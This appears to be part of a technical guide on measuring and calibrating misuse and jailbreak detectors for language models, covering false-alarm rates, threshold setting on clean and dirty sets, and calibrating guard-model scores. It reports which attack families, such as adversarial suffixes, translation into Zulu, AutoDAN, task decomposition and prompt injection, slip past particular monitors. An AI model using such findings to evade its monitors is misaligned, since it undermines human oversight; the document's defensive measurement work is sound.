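The safe approach is to measure the second detector's error rates on items that the first has flagged. Choosing different kinds of detector may also help. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with two separate classifiers that read the text. On attempts to extract information about weapons, the probe's scores were less correlated with one classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. But the comparison used attacks, so it doesn't show whether the detectors raise false alarms on the same harmless requests.

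In the full system, the probe reads all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of both scores to decide whether to refuse. It refused 0.05% of queries, about one for every 110 escalations, so users never noticed most of the probe's alarms. Because the probe's score also counts in the final decision, the second stage is not a fully separate check.

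Kramár and colleagues accept their probe's verdict when its score is very high or very low, and send only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 8% of prompts going to Gemini, the combination had a lower error rate than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide. This saves money on clear cases, but Gemini never checks a harmless prompt that the probe scores very high.

People can also do the second check, if the first leaves few enough items. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation right after responding and gives it a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 0.1% of conversations were harmful and these rates held, about 7% of the method's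 alarms would be real. Reviewers who start with the highest priority scores should find a higher proportion of real harm. These rates are measured against the stronger classifier's verdicts, so harm that both overlook doesn't count as a miss.

A review at Anthropic shows how much a second check can narrow a set of alarms. For eleven months, the company's filters for biological weapons did not run on the traffic of contractors who were helping to train and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read the contractors' side of about 133 million exchanges. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models' safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning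 misuse, though a handful of the conversations had both good and bad potential uses. Many of the 1,197 flags may have been correct about the content, since testers write dangerous requests on purpose. Whether they count as false alarms depends on whether "positive" means dangerous text or a dangerous person. Reading the flagged transcripts also can't show how many dangerous ones Sonnet 5 missed.

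### False alarms over repeated tries

A detector that rarely flags any single harmless item can still raise frequent false alarms for someone who sends many. If the false-positive rate is *f* and the detector's errors on *n* harmless items are independent, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − (1 − f)^n

A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate will flag at least one of 100 harmless samples 63% of the time. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. A safe model can therefore look unsafe if a tester draws 100 answers and counts an attack as successful when a judge flags any of them.

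In practice, errors are rarely independent. A detector that always gives the same verdict on the same text will flag a harmless question either every time or never. False alarms also cluster by subject. Anthropic's first-generation classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam set, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. At the higher rate, and assuming independent errors, a chemist asking ten such questions would have about a 95% chance of at least one false alarm, while someone who only asks for recipes might never see one.

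Some detectors also score a single answer repeatedly as the model writes it, and one high score is enough to stop the answer. To prevent one odd word from cutting off a harmless answer, Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) and used a running average in deployment.

### False-alarm rates in production

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first system refused 0.38% of harmless queries and the new one 0.05%, or 380 and 50 per 100,000. An earlier Anthropic page had described the first system's effect on refusals as not statistically significant, which didn't mean there was no effect.

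The new figure comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues call it a "shadow deployment", which usually means that a system's verdicts are recorded but don't affect users. They define the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, including harmful ones. If harm is very rare, this is almost the same as the share of harmless queries refused, but neither number gives the precision, which is the share of refusals that are justified. If 2 in 100,000 queries were dangerous, as in Axelsson's example, at most 2 of every 50 refusals would be justified.

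Anthropic describes the change in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. Part of that drop probably comes from where the company set its thresholds. When Cunningham and colleagues tested a system of the older type with a newly chosen threshold, it refused 0.073% of production queries. The drop from that rate to 0.05% is about a third. Two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but they cost more to run and testers broke through them more often.

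The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 are much broader. At its launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions and sent the flagged queries to Claude Opus 4.8. This rate per session is hard to compare with a rate per query. If 5% of sessions had at least one flag and every session had 20 queries, the rate per query could be anywhere from 0.25%, if each flagged session had one flag, to 5%, if every query in those sessions was flagged.

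Some of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that it would prefer to allow but blocks in case they are dangerous, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% by August. A high false-positive rate may therefore reflect a company's choice more than the limits of its detector.

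### Benchmark mixes and real traffic

Production flag rates also limit how common harm can be. The flags include all the harm the detector catches, so prevalence can't exceed the flag rate divided by the sensitivity. If the system that refused 0.05% of queries caught at least half of the dangerous ones, at most 0.1% of queries were dangerous. Harmful items would then be at least 450 times as common in the HarmBench set as in that system's traffic.

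That ceiling covers only requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Broader categories, such as harassment or self-harm, are probably much more common, so each company needs to estimate how common harm is in its own traffic, using its own definition of harm.

A balanced benchmark is still a sensible way to measure sensitivity and specificity, but its harmless items may be easier than those in real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several detectors to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. One detector, MTK, then flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on which of four language models it was monitoring. If the false-positive rate is wrong by that much, Bayes' rule will give the wrong probability that a flagged prompt is harmful, even with the right prevalence.

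A company can check the false-positive rate on its own traffic without labelling anything. When harm is rare, almost everything the detector sees is harmless, so the false-positive rate can be at most slightly higher than the share of all traffic it flags.

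## Setting the threshold on held-out clean and dirty sets

Ordinary traffic is nearly all harmless, so a company can use it to choose a detector's threshold as well as to check its false-positive rate. The basic procedure requires two sets of items the detector has never seen, a clean set of harmless items and a dirty set of harmful ones.

### From two sets to an operating point

Someone first decides how many false alarms are tolerable, say 1%. They score every clean item, sort the scores and place the threshold so that 1% of the clean items lie at or above it. Statisticians call this point the 99th percentile, or the 0.99 quantile. Running the detector on the dirty set at that threshold then gives its sensitivity. Here is an invented example with 1,000 clean and 200 dirty items:

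| Threshold | Clean items flagged, of 1,000 | Dirty items flagged, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 150 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 180 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 190 |

Limiting the false-positive rate to 1% on the clean set gives a threshold of 0.8 and a sensitivity of 75%. Because the threshold was chosen to produce that 1%, measuring the false-positive rate requires a second clean set.

The dirty set should play no part in choosing the threshold either. If someone tries many thresholds on a sample and keeps the one that looks best, part of its apparent advantage is luck. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They treated 44,503 people from 100 studies as a complete population and drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes. In each sample they chose the cutoff with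 the highest Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. With 100 people per sample, the sensitivity measured at the chosen cutoff was 6.4 percentage points too high on average, and with 1,000 people it was still 1.8 points too high. Specificity was off by less than a point. About 10% of the people had depression, so a sample of 100 contained only about ten cases, and chance variation in a few of their scores could move the cutoff.

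A team with too few items for separate threshold-setting and test sets can use cross-validation. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a paper on a detector for reviewing conversations, first compares models at thresholds chosen on the same items used to score them. It then repeats the comparison with five-fold cross-validation, where each fifth of the items takes a turn as the test set for a threshold set on the other four fifths. All messages from one conversation stay on the same side of each split because they are too similar to count as unseen data if separated.

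Some detectors offer few thresholds to choose from. *Iris Content Guard* points out that models that reason before giving a verdict tend to produce scores close to 0 or 1, so a slightly stricter limit on false alarms can greatly reduce sensitivity. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports an extreme case with gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI guard model. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate was within a hundred-millionth of 1, and numerical noise decided some of the verdicts. Between 17% and 25% of requests got a different verdict when the model ran again.

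### Fixing the miss rate or pricing the errors

A service for people in crisis might prefer to limit misses. To miss at most 10% of harmful items, it sets the threshold so that 10% of the dirty items score below it, then measures the false-positive rate on the clean set. In the example, the threshold is 0.6 and the false-positive rate is 5%.

A limit on misses holds only for harm that resembles the dirty set, and new kinds of attack keep appearing. So Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built detectors from safe data alone, which flag anything that looks different from that data. On all six models they tested, these detectors had a lower AUROC than a probe trained on labelled harm, so examples of harm are still worth collecting. But a company has far more harmless than harmful traffic to sample from, so a limit on false alarms is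 easier to keep than a limit on misses.

A third option is to put a price on each error and choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost per item:

cost = prevalence × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. For 100,000 items, the total costs in the example, counted in false alarms, are roughly:

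| Threshold | Cost at 1% prevalence | Cost at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40,400 | 4,400 |
| 0.8 | 26,000 | 3,500 |
| 0.6 | 15,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.4 | 19,900 | 15,500 |

The best of the four thresholds is 0.6 if 1% of items are harmful and 0.8 if 0.1% are. A cost-based threshold therefore depends on prevalence, which is often uncertain, while a threshold that fixes the false-positive rate does not. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* makes the same distinction for statistical tests in general.

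In theory, the best detector under either approach flags an item when its likelihood ratio is high enough. This ratio compares how often such an item occurs among harmful items with how often it occurs among harmless ones. With costs, the cutoff for the ratio is

(cost of a false alarm × (1 − prevalence)) / (cost of a miss × prevalence)

which is about 1 at 1% prevalence and about 10 at 0.1%. With a fixed false-positive rate, the cutoff is whatever value produces that rate.

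Kramár and colleagues chose their probes' thresholds by minimising the same weighted average of error rates that they used to score detectors. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. These weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so one missed attack can count for more than one false alarm despite its lower weight. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, one missed attack would count as much as 100 false alarms on ordinary traffic.

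Assigning relative weights to misses and false alarms works well when people can agree on the weights. In *Neyman-Pearson classification*, Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018) consider a fixed error rate more natural when people can't agree, or when it seems immoral to weigh the errors against each other, as in some medical diagnoses. A fixed rate still involves a trade-off between the two errors. At 0.1% prevalence, choosing a threshold of 0.8 over 0.6 in the example lets through 15 more harmful items per 100,000 and avoids about 4,000 false alarms. That is one extra miss for every 266 false alarms avoided, a ratio worth calculating to see whether it seems reasonable.

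### Why the plain quantile overshoots its target

If 10 of 1,000 clean items score above a threshold, the detector's false-positive rate on all harmless traffic could still be more than 1%, because the clean set is a sample and its highest scores might be a little lower than usual. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this with 1,000 artificial datasets whose true error rates they could calculate. They set each threshold so that at most 5% of the clean items in the dataset lay above it. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false-positive rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

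Their solution is the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm. It takes its name from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who worked out how to detect as much as possible at a fixed rate of false alarms, and it works with any detector that produces a score. The user chooses a limit α for the false-positive rate and a tolerated chance δ of exceeding it. The steps are:

1. Score *n* clean items that played no part in training the detector, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
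2. For each rank *k*, calculate the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds α if the detector flags everything above the *k*-th score.
3. Use the lowest *k* for which this chance is at most δ.

The chance in step 2 is at most

v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*.

The formula is based on an ideal threshold, the unknown score that exactly a share α of all harmless items exceed. Each clean item scores below it with probability 1 − α. The *k*-th score is too low only if it lies below the ideal threshold, which means that at least *k* of the *n* clean items do. The sum is the binomial probability of that event, and it doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed.

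With 1,000 clean items and a limit of 1%, it gives:

| Clean items above the threshold | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 58% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 5 | 6.6% |
| 4 | 2.9% |

For 95% confidence, the chance has to be 5% or less, so only 4 clean items may lie above the threshold, not 10. In the first example, this raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers sensitivity from 75% to 60%. With a larger clean set, the threshold doesn't have to rise as much. With 10,000 items, 83 may lie above it, compared with 100 under the plain method.

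There is also a minimum size. Even with no clean item above the threshold, the set has to be large enough to rule out a rate of α, which by the reasoning behind the rule of three means

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Limiting the false-positive rate to 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 clean items. A 1% limit takes 299, and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995. It is better to use more than the minimum. With only 59 items, the threshold has to be above all of their scores, and the false-positive rate will average about 1.7%, a third of what the user was willing to accept. The classifier will then miss harmful items that a lower threshold would have caught.

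The same minimums apply to a limit on misses, with dirty items in place of clean ones. For detectors with several grades of severity, *HNPclassifier* (2026) provides software that applies the method to each grade, from most to least serious.

*Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) explains that the guarantee fails if the clean items also helped to train the detector. Their scores are no longer independent, and the detector will usually have learned to score them low. However, when there are few items, holding some back leaves little data for training. With 50 items in the class whose errors matter most, a 5% limit on those errors and 90% confidence, the umbrella algorithm needs 45 items to set the threshold, which leaves 5 for training. In a simulation of this case, its error rate on the other class was 61%. A method that used all the data for both training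 and setting the threshold reduced this to 45%, but it assumes bell-shaped distributions.

This is mostly a concern for people who train their own probes, because companies that use a ready-made guard model can draw as many fresh items as they need from their own traffic. Those items must also be independent and come from the same population as future traffic. Conformal methods rank scores similarly and need similar assumptions.

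The plain quantile usually overshoots by only a little. With 10 of 1,000 clean items above the threshold, there is a 5% chance that the true rate is over 1.7%. A clean set from the wrong source can cause a much larger error.

### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested five jailbreak detectors using a clean set that was tidier than real traffic. One of them, MTK, flagged up to 27% of real users' harmless prompts instead of 5%. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Four of the detectors use the internal state of the model they protect. MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. GradSafe makes a similar comparison using gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model. HiddenDetect checks the activations for signs of refusal, and the fourth detector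 is a linear probe. The fifth is a baseline that measures perplexity, or how improbable a prompt's text is according to a language model.

The researchers ran each detector on four open chat models, all small and from 2023 or 2024, against twelve families of published attacks. They first set the thresholds at the 95th percentile of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. The false-positive rate should then have been about 5%. On 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains messages from real users, it was:

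| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Two hundred prompts is a small clean set, but the researchers calculated that chance alone would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%. MTK raised fewer false alarms when they set its threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat than when they used Dolly. On WildChat, a second collection of real messages, the thresholds set on Dolly produced false-alarm rates above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

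The Dolly prompts scored lower than the real ones, which put the thresholds too low. For MTK and the linear probe, this is probably because both had used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. The researchers removed exact duplicates from the clean set, but the remaining prompts still came from a source the detectors already treated as harmless.

Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat instead lowered MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But on Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate across the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, which showed how much its earlier performance had depended on the extra false alarms.

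The averages hid families that MTK almost never caught, even though their AUROC was above 0.9. These are some of its results at the new 5% thresholds:

| Attack family | Model | AUROC | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (adds a suffix) | Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Translation into Zulu | Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| SAA (adds a suffix) | Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
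| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | Llama-3 | 0.984 | 95.6% |

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every attack in a family at a given threshold. If every attack scored higher than exactly 94% of harmless prompts, the AUROC would be 0.94, but a threshold that flags the top 5% of harmless prompts would catch none of the attacks. Something close to this happened with SAA on Llama-2, where the attacks' scores were bunched just below the threshold. Allowing 7.6% false alarms instead of 5.4% raised detection from 11.4% to 100%. A small sampling error in the clean set could therefore have determined whether the detector appeared to catch all of these attacks or only a few.

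Other detectors had the same problem as MTK. Of the 16 pairs of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, no internal detector had an average detection rate above 41.6% across the families, although the highest average AUROC was 0.962. The perplexity baseline's average detection rate was much lower, between 12% and 25% with thresholds set for 5% false alarms, but it caught every SAA attack on three of the four models because the suffixes look so improbable.

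Giving MTK examples of the attack it missed improved detection in some cases and reduced it in others. The researchers replaced 200 of its 800 malicious examples with prompts shaped like SAA attacks and set new thresholds. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%, a drop that a developer testing only on SAA would have missed. On Mistral, SAA detection got worse and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

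The attackers in this study did not adapt to the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably be detected less often. Detection rates may also differ for newer models. The finding about clean sets depends less on these systems, because any threshold set on low-scoring clean text will raise too many false alarms on clean text that scores higher.

### What the clean set must contain

The best clean set is a random sample of the traffic that the detector will screen. Traffic from another service may not be similar enough. Karne set thresholds for seven detectors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts, and the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations. Thresholds that flagged 1% of the LMSYS prompts flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat ones. The two collections differ in language, among other things, with about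 46% of the WildChat prompts in English compared with 79% of the LMSYS ones.

Harmful requests in raw traffic matter little if they are much rarer than the false alarms allowed. Suppose 0.1% of 100,000 requests are harmful and the threshold flags the top 1%. At most 100 of the 1,000 flagged requests are harmful, so the false-positive rate is at least 0.9%. With a limit of 0.05%, the threshold would flag only 50 requests, so even a detector that ranked all 100 harmful requests at the top would miss half of them. For limits that strict, someone has to read the highest-scoring requests and remove the harmful ones.

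*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) shows how far mislabelled items can distort the umbrella algorithm. In one simulation, 15% of the set used for the threshold belonged to the other class, and a threshold fitted to this set with a target error rate of 5% had a true error rate of only 0.6%. If the set is meant to be clean, the detector raises very few false alarms but misses about 70% of harmful items, compared with 36% at the correct threshold. The paper's correction needs an estimate of the contamination that is sure not to be too high, because an estimate that is only right on average would sometimes correct too much and push the true error rate above the target.

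A filter that removes everything another detector calls toxic from the clean set will also remove harmless items that look toxic. Those items are the most likely to cause false alarms, so without them the set is too easy and the threshold can end up too low.

Harmless items that resemble harmful ones belong in a separate set. If a team mixes them into the clean set, the threshold depends on how many it happened to add. Kramár and colleagues measured false alarms separately on ordinary short prompts, harmless security questions, harmless multi-turn conversations and long inputs from random traffic. They used the results on ordinary short prompts to help set the threshold, and the other results showed which users would get false alarms at that threshold.

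### What the dirty set must contain

A dirty set should include kinds of harm that the detector's developers did not prepare it for. Kramár and colleagues used five kinds of attack in the final test of their probes. Three appeared in neither the training data nor the data for choosing thresholds: attacks inside long inputs, existing jailbreaks, and prompts from an automated search for weaknesses.

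A dirty set's size can be misleading if its items are nearly the same. The 500 SAA attacks in MTK's published test data all used the same underlying request with different suffixes, so Tehabsim and colleagues built another 850 attacks from different requests. Detection stayed low, at 11.2% on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3, so the weakness was real, but the original 500 could not have shown that. Without the suffixes, MTK caught over 93% of the same requests on both models, so a dirty set made of plain requests would have missed the problem.

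Catching a harmful request prevents little harm if the protected model would have refused it anyway. Karne sent 647 harmful requests, in several wordings, to an open model and recorded which ones it answered at least once in eight tries. At a 1% false-positive rate, all seven detectors caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones. For the wording that the model answered most often, the ratio of these two shares ranged from 1.1 to 6.4 across detectors. The model and the detectors seem to rely on similar cues, so they miss the same requests. Combining two detectors while holding the total false-positive rate at 1% barely helped.

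Four of the detectors were also tested on requests sorted by a second model's answers. The pattern was similar, though for gpt-oss-safeguard the gap nearly disappeared in one wording. All the requests were single messages in English, so the size of the gap in other languages or longer conversations is unknown. Flags on refused requests can still be useful, for example to identify an account that keeps asking. But a company that wants to know what a detector adds to its model's refusals should run the model on the dirty set and report sensitivity separately for the requests the model answers.

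Sensitivity also has to be reported by type of harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests guard models on decomposition, in which someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, and injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. With false positives limited to 10%, Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of the decomposition cases but 49% of the injection cases, and Qwen3Guard caught 69% and 24%.

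An overall sensitivity figure would depend on the mix of cases in the dirty set. Llama Guard 4's sensitivity would be 80% if nine tenths of the set were decomposition cases, but 52% if nine tenths were injection cases. Neither figure would apply to a service with a different mix, and an attacker can choose the type that the detector misses more often.

A team needs enough items of each type to report separate figures. Karne's 647 requests include 130 about hate and harassment but only 37 about cyberattacks. Splitting those 37 by whether the model answered them would leave even fewer in each group, so a team that wants both breakdowns has to plan to collect enough items for them when it builds the dirty set.

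## Turning a score into a probability

To set a threshold, a company only needs scores that rank harmful items above harmless ones. A reviewer with time for one conversation in ten, or a company weighing a needless refusal against a miss, would also like to know whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm. Raw scores are rarely accurate probabilities, but a labelled sample can show how far off they are and often helps to correct them.

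### Why scores crowd towards 0 and 1

In terms of the gap *z*, the raw value for "unsafe" minus the raw value for "safe", the formula for a guard model's score becomes

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9 and a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99.

In training, the penalty for each example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. The penalty is 0.105 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.010 at 0.99, so a wider gap between the scores reduces the penalty even on examples the model already gets right. Confident mistakes carry a large penalty, which in theory keeps the probabilities in line with the model's accuracy. But a large model can learn to get nearly all of its training examples right, and then few mistakes remain to limit the gap. The model is then just as confident on unfamiliar text, where it makes more mistakes.

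In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) also blame training on a single answer word, which lets a model rely on a few telling fragments. When they revealed prompts to guard models a tenth at a time, the score often jumped from low to nearly 1 as soon as a suspicious phrase appeared. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect with one word. Llama-Guard gave a blank prompt a 76% chance of being safe, but gave a prompt containing only the word "unsafe" an 18% chance.

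### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To check a detector's scores, sort a labelled sample into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its items that are truly harmful. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram, and calibrated scores lie on its diagonal. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

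ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |average score − share harmful|

Here is an invented sample of 1,000 answers:

| Score | Items | Average score | Truly harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 900 | 0.02 | 9 (1%) | 0.01 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.50 | 18 (30%) | 0.20 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 40 | 0.95 | 18 (45%) | 0.50 |

The ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.06 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.50, or 4.1%. Liu and colleagues count anything above 10% as poor, so this detector passes. Yet fewer than half of the answers in the top bin are harmful, although their scores average 0.95. If the sample had 9,000 more answers like those in the bottom bin, the ECE would fall to 1.3%, but the top bin would be just as poorly calibrated.

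A common variant makes the problem even harder to see. Many papers, including the one by Liu and colleagues, bin items by the model's confidence in its verdict and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. An answer scored 0.02 then counts as a verdict with 98% confidence and shares a bin with answers scored 0.95. In the example, the bin for confidence above 0.8 would hold 940 answers with an average confidence of 97.9% and an accuracy of 96.7%, which shrinks the 50-point gap to about one point.

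Errors can also cancel within a bin. If half of a bin's items score 0.82 and are all harmful, and the other half score 0.98 and are 80% harmful, the bin's gap is zero. Errors for different demographic groups can cancel in the same way. Narrower bins reduce the cancelling, but with few items in each, chance differences push the ECE up. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well language models judge their own certainty, warns that the ECE depends on the number of bins and adds a smoothed version without bin edges.

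Two other measures need no bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the true label, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Log loss is the average of the training penalty described above, and it penalizes confident mistakes most. Both also depend on how well the detector separates the classes, so neither measures calibration alone. For a detector that flags rare harm, the most useful check is probably also the simplest, which is to examine the top bin separately and compute a confidence interval for its share of harmful items.

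### Repairs that need labelled items

Temperature scaling divides the gap *z* by a single number *T*:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A *T* above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. With *T* = 2, for example, 0.99 becomes 0.91. The usual way to choose *T* is to minimise log loss on labelled items not used in training. A fairly small set is enough, because *T* is the only number to fit. The method fails when scores are all too high or all too low, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the value of *T*.

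Platt scaling adds a shift:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × z + b)))

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling is the special case with no shift, where *b* is zero. Fitting *a* and *b* is an ordinary logistic regression and needs labelled examples of both classes. The shift can correct a detector whose scores are too high overall, but it also reflects how common harm is in the labelled sample, so the corrected scores will be too high on traffic with less harm. If the true relation between score and risk isn't S-shaped, no choice of *a* and *b* will fit it.

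Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. Its algorithm sorts the items by score and gives each harmful item a value of 1 and each harmless item a 0. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it merges the two and gives both their average, and it repeats this until the values never fall. Suppose six items, from lowest to highest score, have the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth are out of order, so both become 0.5, giving 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the method as binning with edges learned from the data.

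The example also shows the method's weakness on small samples, since the top two items get a probability of 1 based on two labels. Merging also leaves items tied, which discards part of the ranking. *ConformalGuard* (2026) explains that when a prompted model uses only a handful of distinct scores, isotonic regression becomes a lookup table and can't separate items with the same score.

The evidence on which repair is best is mixed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective, citing earlier experiments in which it matched or beat isotonic regression. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, ran nearly 2,000 experiments and judged each repair by whether it improved the Brier score. On yes-or-no tasks, the top three methods were Platt scaling and two close relatives, provided Platt scaling was applied to the gap *z* or its equivalent rather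 than to the probability. Methods based on bins tended to lower the ECE but worsen the Brier score. On one large group of tasks, though, no method consistently beat leaving the scores alone. None of the experiments used language models, so for a guard model the results are little more than a reason to try Platt scaling first.

### Repairs that need no labels

Contextual calibration tries to measure a model's leaning by giving it an empty input, such as a space. It divides the probability of each answer word by the probability that the word got on the empty input, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In terms of odds:

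new odds of "unsafe" = old odds × P(safe | empty) / P(unsafe | empty)

The method assumes that a neutral model would rate an empty prompt as equally likely to be safe or unsafe. But an empty prompt is harmless, and a good guard model should classify it as safe. WildGuard does, with 99.5% probability, so the method multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by 199 for every prompt. This raises a 1% probability of "unsafe" to 67%.

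Batch calibration replaces the empty input with a batch of real, unlabelled items and divides by the average probability of each word across the batch. An item whose score equals the batch average always comes out at 50%. That may be reasonable if about half the batch is harmful, but on ordinary traffic, where the average score might be 1%, it would rate many harmless items as likely threats.

### Results on nine guard models

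Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling and both of these label-free methods on nine guard models, six of which can classify prompts as well as responses. On the ordinary benchmarks, the lowest average ECE was 14.4% on prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, from MD-Judge. Several models, including Llama-Guard and WildGuard, gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

Averaging the published results across models gives these values for ECE:

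| Items | No repair | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 21.1% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 25.7% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 50.8% | 49.1% | 43.9% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary responses | 21.3% | 19.8% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Responses to jailbreaks | 20.3% | 18.1% | 24.6% | 17.9% |

Calibration was far worse on jailbreak prompts than on ordinary ones. The jailbreak prompts are all harmful, so the error mostly reflects attacks that the guard models confidently classified as safe. Temperature scaling cannot lower a model's confidence in its verdict below 50%, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy remains wherever the model is wrong most of the time. It reduced Llama-Guard's calibration error only from 69.3% to 65.6%.

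Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works better for prompts and temperature scaling for responses. The conclusion about responses is well supported. Temperature scaling improved eight of the nine models on ordinary responses, although the researchers had fitted each temperature to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts. The exception was MD-Judge, which was not overconfident initially and whose error rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The researchers add in their conference slides that labelled items from the target domain give better results.

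The case for contextual calibration is weaker. It lowered the average error on ordinary prompts for five of the six models, but two of the seven prompt sets contain only harmful prompts. If a model calls empty prompts safe, contextual calibration pushes it towards "unsafe", which reduces its error on those two sets. WildGuard's error there fell from 4.4% to 0.2% and from 6.3% to 0.1%, but on OpenAI Moderation, where most prompts are harmless, it rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. Across the five sets that contain both kinds of prompt, contextual calibration raised the average error for four of the six models. A company whose traffic is nearly all harmless should expect results more like those on OpenAI Moderation.

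Batch calibration failed in the opposite direction. On the two all-harmful sets, it pulled scores down towards the middle and raised WildGuard's error to 25.2% and 30.6%.

Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the response. Llama-Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar, another open model. Liu and colleagues suspect that guard models trained on one model's responses don't adapt well to another's. Each group had only 33 to 69 responses, so some of the variation is chance, but a temperature fitted on one chatbot's output needs to be rechecked before it is used on another's.

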